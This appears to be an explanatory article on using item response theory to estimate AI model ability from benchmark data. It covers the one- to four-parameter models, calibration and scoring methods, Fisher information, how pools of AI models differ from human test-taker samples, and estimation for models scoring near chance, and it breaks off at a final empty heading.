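# Estimating the ability of AI models when scores run from chance to near perfect

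## Item response models and how they estimate ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use answers to test questions to measure something that can't be observed directly, such as skill in mathematics. Each test taker gets a number for ability, each question gets one or more numbers for its properties, and a formula uses these numbers to calculate the chance of a right answer. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest version in 1960. In 1968, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out a general framework, and Allan Birnbaum introduced two of the models that educational testing still relies on. Most national and international school surveys, including PISA, now use IRT, according to *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021). Over the past decade, researchers have also applied IRT to AI evaluation, with language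 models in place of students.

The percentage of right answers counts easy and hard questions equally, so it is a poor way to compare test takers who answered different questions. An ability estimate accounts for the difficulty of the questions each test taker answered, and it comes with a standard error. The size of that error depends on how well the test's difficulty matches the test taker's ability. For example, a math exam for ten-year-olds is nearly useless for ranking professional mathematicians, because they would all get everything right. This problem is common in AI evaluation, because the models being tested range from ones that guess at random to ones that rarely make mistakes.

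### The response matrix

IRT starts from a table with one row per test taker and one column per item, which is a single scored question or task. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this table the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on AI evaluation. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter from the textbook's online edition, gives the sizes of many real response matrices. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, covers 48 AI models and 12,257 items. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to resolve, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each of its rows is an AI model with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search, run tools and recover from errors, so any ability estimate applies to the model and scaffold together.

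Some cells may be empty. In LiveCodeBench, which has 72 AI models and 1,055 programming problems, 11.2% of the cells are empty because the older models ran only on the earlier problems. IRT can work from the filled cells alone, provided the rows and columns overlap enough to place all the models and problems on a common scale.

### From one parameter to four

Take one item, a four-option multiple-choice question in chemistry, and suppose its difficulty is b = 1 on a scale where the average test taker sits at 0. The one-parameter logistic model, in practice the same formula as the Rasch model, gives the chance of a right answer as

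P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. A test taker at θ = 1 has even odds on the chemistry item, and every further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. At θ = 2 the chance is 0.73, and at θ = 0 it is 0.27.

Items also differ in how well they separate test takers of different ability. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a discrimination parameter, a. If the chemistry item has a = 2, the chance of success climbs from 0.12 at θ = 0 to 0.88 at θ = 2, and the curve is twice as steep at its midpoint as it was with a = 1. An item whose discrimination is near zero provides almost no information about ability, and a negative value, usually a sign of a faulty answer key, means that more able test takers are less likely to answer correctly.

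Someone who knows no chemistry can still guess the right answer from four options, and neither formula allows for this. The three-parameter model therefore adds a lower asymptote, c, which is the chance of success for a test taker of extremely low ability. Stanford University's *Models*, another chapter of the online textbook, suggests a value near 0.25 when test takers guess at random among four options. This asymptote is often called the guessing parameter, but it need not equal one over the number of options, because even a weak test taker can rule out an absurd wrong answer.

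At the other end, the best test takers may fail an item now and then because its wording is ambiguous or they slip. An upper asymptote, d, caps the curve at some value below 1. With all four parameters the formula reads

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and the simpler models are special cases of it. Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and a = 1 on top of that gives the Rasch model. The table follows the chemistry item through all four.

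| Chance of success at ability | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter (b = 1) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Two parameters (a = 2) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Three parameters (c = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Four parameters (d = 0.95) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

With the asymptotes included, a test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a success rate halfway between c and d, here 0.60, instead of one half. The lower asymptote matters most for weak test takers, raising the chance of success at an ability of −2 from almost zero to 0.25. The upper asymptote matters most for strong ones, lowering the chance by 0.05 at an ability of 4 and by almost nothing at −2. The fourth parameter is seldom used in human testing, where few people have an ability as high as 4.

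Published discriminations are not always on the same scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702, an old convention that brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve. A discrimination of 1 in their notation is therefore 1.702 in the formula above.

All four models assume that a single ability accounts for everything a test taker's answers have in common, and that the chance of success rises with that ability. They also assume that the answers are independent of one another given that ability, an assumption that fails when several items depend on the same reading passage. Real data seldom satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. Chen and colleagues note that tests of fit typically reject IRT models when the sample is reasonably large, so in practice the question is how much the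 misfit matters for the intended use.

### Calibration

Estimation has two parts, calibration and scoring. Calibration estimates the item parameters from a response matrix. Scoring then uses those parameters to estimate the ability of each test taker, who may not have been in the calibration sample and may have answered only some of the items. A testing company can therefore calibrate a bank of items once and use it to score new candidates for years. The usual scoring formulas treat the estimated item parameters as exact, so the standard errors of the ability estimates do not include calibration error.

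Calibration is harder because the abilities are unknown, and the standard methods differ in how they handle this. All of them maximize the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under given parameter values.

Joint maximum likelihood estimates every test taker's ability as a separate unknown, along with the item parameters, and assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed across the group. The procedure typically alternates between updating the abilities with the items held fixed and updating the items with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing. In the Rasch model, a test taker's ability estimate goes up if they have more right answers than the current values predict, and down if they have fewer. Because each new test taker adds another unknown, the item estimates for a fixed set of items do not settle on the true values however many people take the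 test, a result that goes back to a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. Rasch difficulties come out too spread out by a factor of roughly J/(J − 1) for J items, which is an excess of 25% on a five-item test and 1% on a hundred-item test. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a set of course notes, identifies discrimination as especially prone to bias.

This flaw gave joint maximum likelihood a bad reputation. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) defends the method on the grounds that the classic objection assumes a fixed number of items, and that the estimates converge if items and test takers both grow in number. Truong and Koyejo accordingly consider the method adequate for AI benchmarks with more than a hundred items, but the number of test takers matters too. Chen and colleagues report that, for a version with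 bounded parameters, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of items or test takers, whichever is smaller, and in a matrix of 48 AI models by 12,257 items the smaller number is 48.

Marginal maximum likelihood, the most common method today, treats the test takers as a random sample from a population and assumes a shape, usually a normal curve, for the population's distribution of ability, called the latent distribution. During calibration, it averages the probability of each person's answers over all the abilities the person might have, weighting each ability by how common it is in the latent distribution, rather than estimating individual abilities. The standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current item parameters to estimate how the test takers are distributed over a grid of perhaps twenty ability values.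 The M-step refits each item to that distribution. *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, from the same course notes, works through both steps with real numbers. For a fixed test, the item estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows, provided the item response model and the assumed shape are right. The assumed distribution also sets the scale's origin and unit, which are otherwise arbitrary.

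Conditional maximum likelihood needs no latent distribution and avoids estimating an ability for every test taker, but it works only for the Rasch family. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers. Suppose two items have difficulties −1 and 1, and consider only the people who got exactly one of them right. The chance that they got the easier item right is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, whatever their ability, because it depends only on the two difficulties. Ability cancels in the same way for any number of items if one compares people with equal totals. A test taker with everything right or everything wrong contributes nothing to the calibration, since only one pattern of answers can produce such a score.

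### Scoring

Once the items have their parameters, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) picks the ability that makes a test taker's actual answers most probable. Under the two-parameter model this is the θ that solves

Σ a(x − P) = 0

where x is 1 or 0 for each item and the sum runs over the items. In words, the discrimination-weighted score that the test taker earned has to equal the one that the model predicts. MLE assumes nothing about where abilities usually lie. It also has no finite answer when every response is right or every response is wrong.

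The other common methods use a prior, a distribution describing which abilities are plausible before seeing the answers. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of plausible abilities after seeing them. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation takes the highest point of the posterior. It adds the slope of the log prior to the left side of the equation above. For a standard normal prior that slope is −θ, which pulls the estimate towards zero more strongly the further away it is. Expected a posteriori (EAP) estimation, which R. Darrell Bock and Robert Mislevy introduced in 1982, takes the mean of the posterior. It can be computed as a weighted average over a grid of abilities, without searching for a maximum. Both estimates are finite for any pattern of answers, and both are pulled towards the centre of the prior, an effect called shrinkage.

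The choice among MLE, MAP and EAP hardly matters on long tests. All three converge to the same value as the number of items grows, under conditions that reasonable models of well-designed tests satisfy. Sinharay (2026) relies on this result in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, a paper on detecting unusual response patterns.

### Fisher information

How far a score can be trusted depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much a response narrows the ability estimate. For a single item the general formula, as Sinharay gives it, is the squared slope of the item's curve divided by P(1 − P). The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), so its information is

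I = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which in the two-parameter model happens where ability equals difficulty. The item's information peaks there, at a²/4. We learn most about ability from an answer when success and failure were equally likely, so a right answer from someone who had a 99% chance of succeeding adds little.

High discrimination makes the peak of an item's information curve higher but narrower, so a test of highly discriminating items measures ability precisely over a short range. At its own difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides four times as much information as an item with a = 1. Three units away, the item with a = 2 provides about 0.01, while the item with a = 1 provides about 0.045.

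Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total information. This approximation assumes a long test, so it is only a rough guide when there are few items.

### A five-item example

Suppose a test taker gets three of five Rasch items right, and the items have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At an ability of θ = 0, the chances of success are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, which add up to an expected score of 2.5. The actual score is half a point higher, so the ability estimate must be above 0. Dividing the half point by the information at θ = 0, which is 0.85, gives a step of about 0.59. At θ = 0.59, the chances are 0.93, 0.83, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20. These add up to 3.0, which matches the actual score, so the ability estimate is about 0.59.

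The five values of P(1 − P) at that ability are 0.06, 0.14, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.16, which sum to 0.83. The standard error is one over the square root of that sum, or 1.10. An approximate 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 2.7, which covers most of a normal population, so five items give only a rough estimate of ability.

The ability estimate is the same whichever three items were right. At θ = 0.59, the probability of getting only the three easiest right is 0.24, and the probability of getting only the three hardest right is about 0.0006, but both probabilities are highest at the same ability. *Likelihoods, Scores and Measures*, a short tutorial, shows the same thing for another five-item test, where every way of getting three items right leads to an estimate of 2.6. Under the two-parameter model, the estimate would depend on which items were right, because right answers on the more discriminating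 items would count for more.

With a standard normal prior, MAP and EAP both put the same test taker at about 0.27, less than half the maximum likelihood value. The prior contributes information of 1, as much as one observation with a standard error of 1, while the test contributes only 0.83. Now suppose the test had six items at each difficulty, thirty in all, and the test taker got eighteen right. Maximum likelihood would again give 0.59, with a standard error of 0.45, and MAP would give 0.49. The two estimates would then differ by only a fraction of the standard error, as the theory of long tests predicts.

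### The setting these tools were built for

Item response methods were developed around tests with thousands of people, some tens of items, and difficulties aimed at the middle of the group. Chen and colleagues describe having far more people than items as the typical case. Recent simulation studies keep to similar conditions. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) uses 20 and 30 items to match the instruments its method is meant for. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) uses a longer test of 128 items, but it draws its 4,096 simulated students from a standard normal distribution and bases its items on PISA.

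The parts of the method work well together in that setting. A large sample gives precise estimates of the item parameters, so treating them as known in scoring does little harm. A normal curve describes a school year group tolerably well. Most people get some items right and some wrong, which keeps their ability estimates finite and their standard errors similar. On the five-item test above, the standard error is 1.1 for a test taker at 0 and 1.3 for one at 2, about the upper limit of the middle 95% of a standard normal population. At 4 it is 2.4, but almost no student is at 4.

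*Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for testing AI more as people are tested, cites uses of IRT in AI evaluation from 2016 onwards, beginning with John Lalor and colleagues, who used it to estimate how well AI systems perform. In 2021, Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues fitted IRT to answers on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and found that items with negative discrimination often had annotation errors. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used it to pick 100 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of nearly 16,000 questions, that were enough to closely estimate an AI model's score on the full test. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, applied related latent-variable models to the Hugging Face leaderboard and compared the resulting ranking with the usual ranking by average score.

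The cost of running huge benchmarks and the uneven quality of their items motivated most of this work, and IRT can help considerably with both. IRT is less helpful when there are few test takers. Takayama and Shimizu warn that a calibration on tens or hundreds of distinct AI models can be much less precise than one on a large human sample, and that giving the same model the same questions again does not add a test taker.

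## How a set of AI models differs from a group of human test takers

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, describe AI benchmarks as having fewer test takers and far more items than human tests, with ability distributions that may be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked. They simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, drawing item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. The estimators that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

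The claim that AI models break the assumptions of IRT estimators combines five premises:

1. Models cover a wider range of ability than the people who sit a typical test.
2. Their abilities do not follow a normal curve.
3. There are few models and many items.
4. Models are not independent draws from a population, because many are variants of one base model.
5. The population changes with every release.

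Any of these premises could be true without the others, and they affect different parts of the estimation. The premise about the normal curve also holds for many groups of people, so it is a weaker argument about AI.

### The range of ability

Scores on SWE-bench Verified range very widely. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs from October 2023 to September 2026, each using one AI model in one scaffold. The weakest run resolved two of the 500 tasks (0.4%), and the strongest resolved 79.2%. All 166 runs failed 27 of the tasks, and at least one run failed each of the others.

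Bulut's model extends the Rasch model, so its abilities are in logits, the units of log odds. Bulut's reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits across runs. The odds of resolving a given task are therefore about 35 times as high for a run one standard deviation above the average as for a run one standard deviation below it. For test takers whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the Rasch model gives a ratio of 7.4.

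Other collections are just as mixed. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) calibrated MMLU on 1,000 open-weight models with between 3.2 million and more than 180 billion parameters. Even a broad set of models can give identical answers to many items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and had to drop the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one.

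A wide range of ability does not by itself violate any estimator's assumptions. The unit of the ability scale is arbitrary, so a normal curve can be as wide as needed, and software that fixes its standard deviation at 1 will report steeper item curves. But estimates are less precise at the ends of the range, where few items match a model's ability. Under the Rasch model, the information in a test is always less than the expected number of right answers, and at the maximum likelihood estimate that expected number equals the actual number. The run with two right answers therefore has information below 2 and a standard error above 0.71 logits, compared with a median of 0.14 across Bulut's runs.

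A score at the floor can also be a mistake in the data. Bulut started with 168 runs. For Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent, the metadata gave a score of 69.6%, but the results file marked every task as unresolved. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same scaffold, the metadata gave 52.8%, but the results file marked 89.8% of the tasks as unresolved. Bulut dropped both runs. Only 41 of the 168 runs had a score in their metadata, so the other 127 could not be checked this way. Including the two bad runs made the estimate of how much ability depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold more than five times as large. The leaderboard also counts a task as unresolved if the run never attempted it or produced no patch, so a low score can reflect missing answers as well as low ability.

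How wide the range is depends on which models the analyst includes. Bulut's data cover three years of rapid progress, but the leading runs are much closer together than the full set. Liu and colleagues, whom Bulut cites, found that paired tests can no longer rank the top entries. The assumption of a wide range therefore holds for leaderboards that pool several years of models, but not for a comparison of the current leaders.

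### The shape of the distribution

Models come in families and generations, and the weakest ones all score close to chance on a multiple-choice test. One would therefore expect their abilities to form clusters, with many bunched at the bottom, rather than follow the normal distribution that marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes. However, human abilities are often not normally distributed either, and testing organisations have still relied on IRT for decades.

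Good evidence supports this objection. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted IRT models to 504 human data sets from 273 studies, once with a normal latent distribution and once with a flexible one. The flexible version estimates a weight for each of 121 ability values from the responses. Lee then measured the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and that of a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. A gap of .10 means that the two distributions differ by ten percentage points in the share of test takers below some point on the ability scale. The gap was larger than .10 in 282 of the data sets (56.0%) and larger than .20 in 93 (18.5%), with a median of .109.

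A distribution can look very different from a normal curve even when the gap is .10. For example, a population could consist of two equal groups, each normal with a standard deviation of 0.44, whose averages are 1.8 apart. Its distribution has two obvious peaks, but its largest gap from the matching normal curve is about .10.

Lee's exact counts depend on the method. For the data sets with more than two response categories, a different flexible estimator agreed with the first on whether the gap exceeded .10 only 76% of the time. But noise alone does not explain the gaps, because the same procedure gave values of about .01 on simulated data from normal populations of 5,000. Lee also reports that in 1989 Micceri judged only 19 of 440 large-sample distributions of observed test scores to be reasonable approximations to a normal curve.

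So a non-normal distribution does not set AI models apart, but some differences remain. Cognitive and educational tests, the human data most like AI capability benchmarks, were closer to normal than most of Lee's collection, with a median gap of .074. Few data sets in the collection had pronounced multiple peaks. Jiang and colleagues took their ability distributions from six benchmarks, which is much weaker evidence than 504 data sets, but model families and generations are an obvious source of clusters.

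More importantly, a large human sample lets the analyst see the shape of the distribution and correct for it. All of Lee's data sets had at least 500 people, while the MMLU-Pro matrix has 48 models. The Lilliefors test, a standard check for normality, measures the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and a normal one fitted to it. If 48 independent models came from a normal population and we knew their abilities exactly, one such sample in twenty would show a gap of about .13 or more. For 1,410 people, roughly the median in Lee's collection, the figure is about .02. A departure from normality as large as the typical human one could easily go unnoticed among 48 models.

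### Few models and many items

Lee's median data set has about 1,410 people and 19 items. Lee left out every data set with fewer than 500 people, so the median number of people overstates the size of human studies in general, but it fairly represents the samples used for serious calibrations. AI benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro instead have more items than models. Stanford University's chapter on data lists 19 models and 1,792 items for HLE, an exam of expert-written questions. WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, has 14 rows and 812 items, and CyBench, a set of security challenges, has 8 rows and 40 items.

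One exception is the matrix for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which has 128 rows and only 89 items. Another is Paquin and Jain's set of 1,000 models, though all of them were open-weight and came from a single leaderboard.

Because there are far more questions than models, abilities can be estimated more precisely than item parameters. A model that has answered all 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions has a very precise ability estimate, provided the item parameters are right. But each question has at most 48 answers from which to estimate both its difficulty and its discrimination. If half of the 48 models get a question right, the standard error of that proportion is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,410 people. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted two-parameter models to eight safety benchmarks with 192 models and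 5,255 items. They report that an ordinary maximum likelihood fit is usually unstable at this scale.

They also expect samples of this size to remain the norm for some time. Developers release a limited number of distinct models, and testing them is expensive. A single agent run on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks can cost hundreds of dollars, according to Bulut.

### Variants of the same base model

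Even the large samples are effectively smaller than their model counts. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) and 50 combinations of base family and size. The usual estimators multiply the probabilities of the rows together, which treats each row as separate evidence. When many rows come from light modifications of the same model, these estimators count much the same evidence repeatedly.

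Survey statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent test takers that would give the same precision. For n test takers in equal groups of m, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two members of the same group on whatever the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose the 1,000 models formed 50 groups of 20. A correlation of 0.1 would leave an effective sample of 345, a correlation of 0.5 would leave 95, and a correlation of 0.9 would leave 55. At 0.5, the true standard error would be more than three times the one that assumes independence. Real groups are also unequal, which makes matters worse. The Llama family alone accounts for 319 of the 1,000 models.

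Bulut divided the variance in ability into shares for the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. The model's share is also the expected correlation between the abilities of two runs that use the same model in different scaffolds. It is 53% across all 166 runs and 81%, with an uncertainty interval from 54% to 93%, among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects. At 81%, ten runs of one model in ten scaffolds provide about as much information about the population's average ability as 1.2 independent runs. The 166 runs use 111 different models, so the loss of information from repeated models is moderate, but models from the same developer may also resemble one another, and the model is undisclosed for 34 of the runs.

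Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. People can also be drawn to the same wrong answer, so this alone doesn't show that models are less independent than people. The stronger evidence is that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often, with agreement reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may be worst among the strongest models.

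Paquin and Jain consider redundancy among the models harmless for item parameters estimated from a thousand models, but not for statistics that count models. For example, 22% of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores fall outside the top 50 on science and mathematics subjects, and removing duplicates raises that figure to 28.8%.

Their view of the item parameters seems too optimistic. They support it by splitting the models at random into two groups of 500 and calibrating each separately, which gave difficulties that correlate at .992. But a random split puts variants of the same base model in both groups, so the two sets of difficulties would match even where they reflect the peculiarities of one family. Paquin and Jain compared models of similar overall ability and found that 30% of items were noticeably easier or harder for Yi models than for Llama models. The share was 43% for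 Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The estimated difficulties must therefore depend to some extent on which families are in the sample.

One way to handle related models is to leave out near-copies. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at .8 or above. This is a rough filter, because two unrelated models of similar ability also produce correlated patterns when both get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong. The correlation that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty is a better sign of a near-copy. Another way is to adjust the standard errors. Takayama and Shimizu use a method that allows for any dependence among one model's answers, but they note that it still treats different models as independent. Treating each base family as a single unit would handle this better, although it would leave Paquin and Jain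 with about fifty units.

School surveys have a milder version of the problem, since pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, though less than fine-tuned copies of one model do. Survey designers know which school each pupil attends, choose the schools at random and adjust for the resemblance, whereas leaderboards have no such design.

### A population that changes with every release

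A school survey might cover the fifteen-year-olds of one country, but it is hard to name the equivalent population for AI models. Takayama and Shimizu note that the models available for testing are not a random selection and keep changing, so adding more of them to a calibration does not reveal the ability distribution of models in general. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues observe in their position paper *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) that the distribution of MMLU scores keeps moving upward, and that overall scores cannot show whether the cause is greater ability or test questions that leaked into the training data.

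A rise in average ability is not a serious problem on its own, because IRT can place groups of different ability on one scale if the items keep the same parameters in every group. Paquin and Jain's data can be used to test that condition. They calibrated MMLU separately on 99 early models, from the Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2 families, and on 606 newer ones, including Llama-3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at .832, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation only to .967. This implies that the two groups, released roughly a year apart, share about three quarters of the reliable variation in difficulty. Guessing may explain part of the difference, because Pythia models score close to chance on MMLU and the two-parameter model does not account for guessing. Even so, an item bank calibrated on one generation of models may measure the next poorly.

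New releases also affect which cells of the response matrix are empty. The gaps in LiveCodeBench are not random, because older models never attempted the latest problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, as Stanford University's chapter points out, so the answers to those problems come mostly from strong models. This probably does little harm here, because all the models answered at least 713 of the same problems, enough to estimate each model's ability well. If the common set were short, marginal maximum likelihood would rely more on the assumed distribution of ability, which would pull the strong models' estimates towards the average and make the new problems look easier than they are.

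Groups of human test takers usually change slowly enough that a testing company can treat this year's candidates as similar to last year's. AI models change faster, so a calibration based on them can be out of date within a year.

### The assumption that each premise breaks

| Premise | Assumption it breaks | Where estimators rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of ability | Item difficulties match the abilities of nearly all test takers | Maximum likelihood scoring, which needs a mix of right and wrong answers; standard errors that stay similar across test takers |
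| Skewed, clustered or many-peaked distribution | The latent distribution is normal | Marginal maximum likelihood; MAP and EAP scoring with a normal prior. Joint and conditional maximum likelihood do not assume it |
| Few models, many items | The calibration sample is large | All calibration methods; scoring that treats the item parameters as exact |
| Variants of one base model | Test takers supply independent evidence | The likelihood, which multiplies the rows together; standard errors for item parameters and for the latent distribution |
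| Population changes with each release | One stable population, and item parameters that are the same for every group | Marginal maximum likelihood with a single latent distribution; the use of old item parameters to score new models |

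## Ability estimates for models at or near chance

A model is at chance on a test when its success rate matches that of random guessing. On 100 items with four options each, a random guesser gets 25 right on average, and about 95% of random guessers score between 17 and 33. A model can be at chance on one test and well above it on another, because ability is measured on a scale that extends beyond any single test. For example, a model at chance on a graduate physics exam may do well on primary school science. We can use its physics score to set an upper limit on its ability, but not to estimate how far below that limit it is.

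### Low scores that do not come from guessing

A model that scores near chance overall may still know some of the material. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 language models on 1,100 medical exam questions. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 got 25.0% right, the chance rate for four options, but its accuracy fell steadily from 73.1% on the easiest of five difficulty tiers to 2.6% on the hardest. Random guessing would have given a much flatter profile. The model probably knew some of the easy material and was misled by wrong options on the hardest questions.

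Scores well below chance also need an explanation other than guessing, since only about 1% of random guessers would score 15 or lower on the 100-item test. Possible causes include attractive wrong options, refusals and answers in the wrong format. Luo and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter, and counted refusals, conflicting answers and unrecognisable output as failures. The lowest score, 14.8%, came from a small CodeLlama model specialised in Solidity, a programming language. Some of the questions had ten options, so this score may not be below chance, but a model trained to write code could easily have lost marks for its answer format.

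Counting unreadable answers as wrong can greatly lower an ability estimate. Suppose a model gives 60 readable answers on 100 four-option items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and gets 30 right. Over all 100 items, it scores barely above chance, and its estimated ability is −2.64. Over the 60 readable answers, it gets half right, and its estimated ability is −0.69. The lower estimate makes sense if following the format is part of the skill under test. The higher one is a better measure of knowledge, provided the model did not skip the items it found hardest. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the share of unreadable answers separately. A score at the floor may also be a recording error, as in the two SWE-bench runs that Bulut dropped.

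### Where a lower asymptote fits

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common reading of the three-parameter model, in which a test taker either knows the answer or guesses, and the lower asymptote, c, is the chance that a guess succeeds. This reading suits multiple-choice tests, but in open-ended tasks, such as fixing a software bug, a random attempt almost never succeeds. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) say that a guessing parameter may be meaningful for classification but is inappropriate for video games, where a random player scores poorly.

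Recent data fit this distinction fairly well. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted two- and three-parameter models to the answers of about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. For each fit, they selected the half of the items that were most informative about a model of average ability. On MGSM, which has open-ended math problems, the two halves typically shared about 96% of their items. On the multiple-choice benchmark Global MMLU, they shared about 74%, compared with 50% for two random halves. Adding c therefore changed the selection little for open-ended items and considerably for multiple-choice items. However, the MMLU fits also used far fewer items each, which would make their selections less stable.

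The fitted values of c are harder to interpret. Across languages, the values for individual problems correlated about as strongly on open-ended problems (0.35) as on multiple-choice ones (0.36). Guessing among options cannot explain this consistency on open-ended problems, which have no options. More likely, c reflects whatever lets even weak models solve some problems. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) lists several possible causes, including memorised answers, learned shortcuts and a preference for certain answers.

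Even among people, c is usually below one over the number of options. de Ayala (2022) explains in the textbook chapter *The Three-Parameter Model* that random guessing assumes all options are equally attractive, but test writers deliberately make wrong options tempting. Many psychometricians therefore call c a pseudo-guessing parameter.

The extra parameter seems to improve ability estimates on some benchmarks but not on others. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* compared the two- and three-parameter models in tests that stop once the standard error falls below a set limit. On TruthfulQA, with a limit of 0.1, the three-parameter version had a smaller average error (0.064 against 0.078) and used fewer items (48 against 61). On WinoGrande, with the same limit, its error was larger (0.155 against 0.121), but it used far fewer items (70 against 198).

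### How guessing removes information

Under the three-parameter model, an item's Fisher information is

I = a² ((P − c) / (1 − c))² (1 − P) / P.

When c = 0, this reduces to the two-parameter formula, a²P(1 − P). As ability falls, P approaches c, the squared term approaches zero, and the item stops providing information about ability.

An item that can be guessed gives (P − c) / P times as much information about ability as an otherwise identical item that nobody can guess. This fraction is the share of the success rate P that lies above the guessing floor c. When a model's ability equals the difficulty of a four-option item, P is 0.625 and the item keeps 60% of its information. It keeps a sixth at P = 0.30 and about 4% at P = 0.26, where nearly every right answer is a lucky guess that reveals nothing about ability.

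Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 four-option items correctly, and every item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25. Because the items are identical, the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score, so P = 0.30. Removing the guessing floor gives (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.067, and the ability estimate is the log odds of 0.067, or −2.64. The information is 0.0104 per item, or 1.04 in total, so the standard error is 0.98. Without guessing (c = 0), the standard error at the same ability would be 0.40.

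| Items right out of 100 | Estimated ability | Standard error | Standard error at that ability without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.69 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 40 | −1.39 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 35 | −1.87 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 30 | −2.64 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 28 | −3.18 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| 26 | −4.30 | 4.45 | 0.87 |
| 25 or fewer | Minus infinity | Undefined | Undefined |

When a model scores 25 or lower, every finite ability gives an expected score above the model's actual score. The likelihood keeps rising as ability falls, so the ability estimate is minus infinity. About 55% of random guessers get this estimate. The other 45% get finite estimates that reflect only luck. A guesser who scores 30 gets an estimate 1.7 units higher than one who scores 26, and about 15% of random guessers score 30 or more.

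A model with an ability of −2.1 would score 25 or lower only about 5% of the time, so we can report with reasonable confidence that a model scoring 25 has an ability below −2.1. Ranking such models is pointless, because the test cannot distinguish an ability of −4 from one of −8.

Open-ended tests are much better for estimating low abilities. Only a score of zero gives an estimate of minus infinity. A model that solves 5 of 100 open-ended tasks with a = 1 and b = 0 has an estimated ability of −2.94 with a standard error of 0.46, less than half the standard error for the model that got 30 right on the multiple-choice test.

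### Choosing or estimating the asymptote

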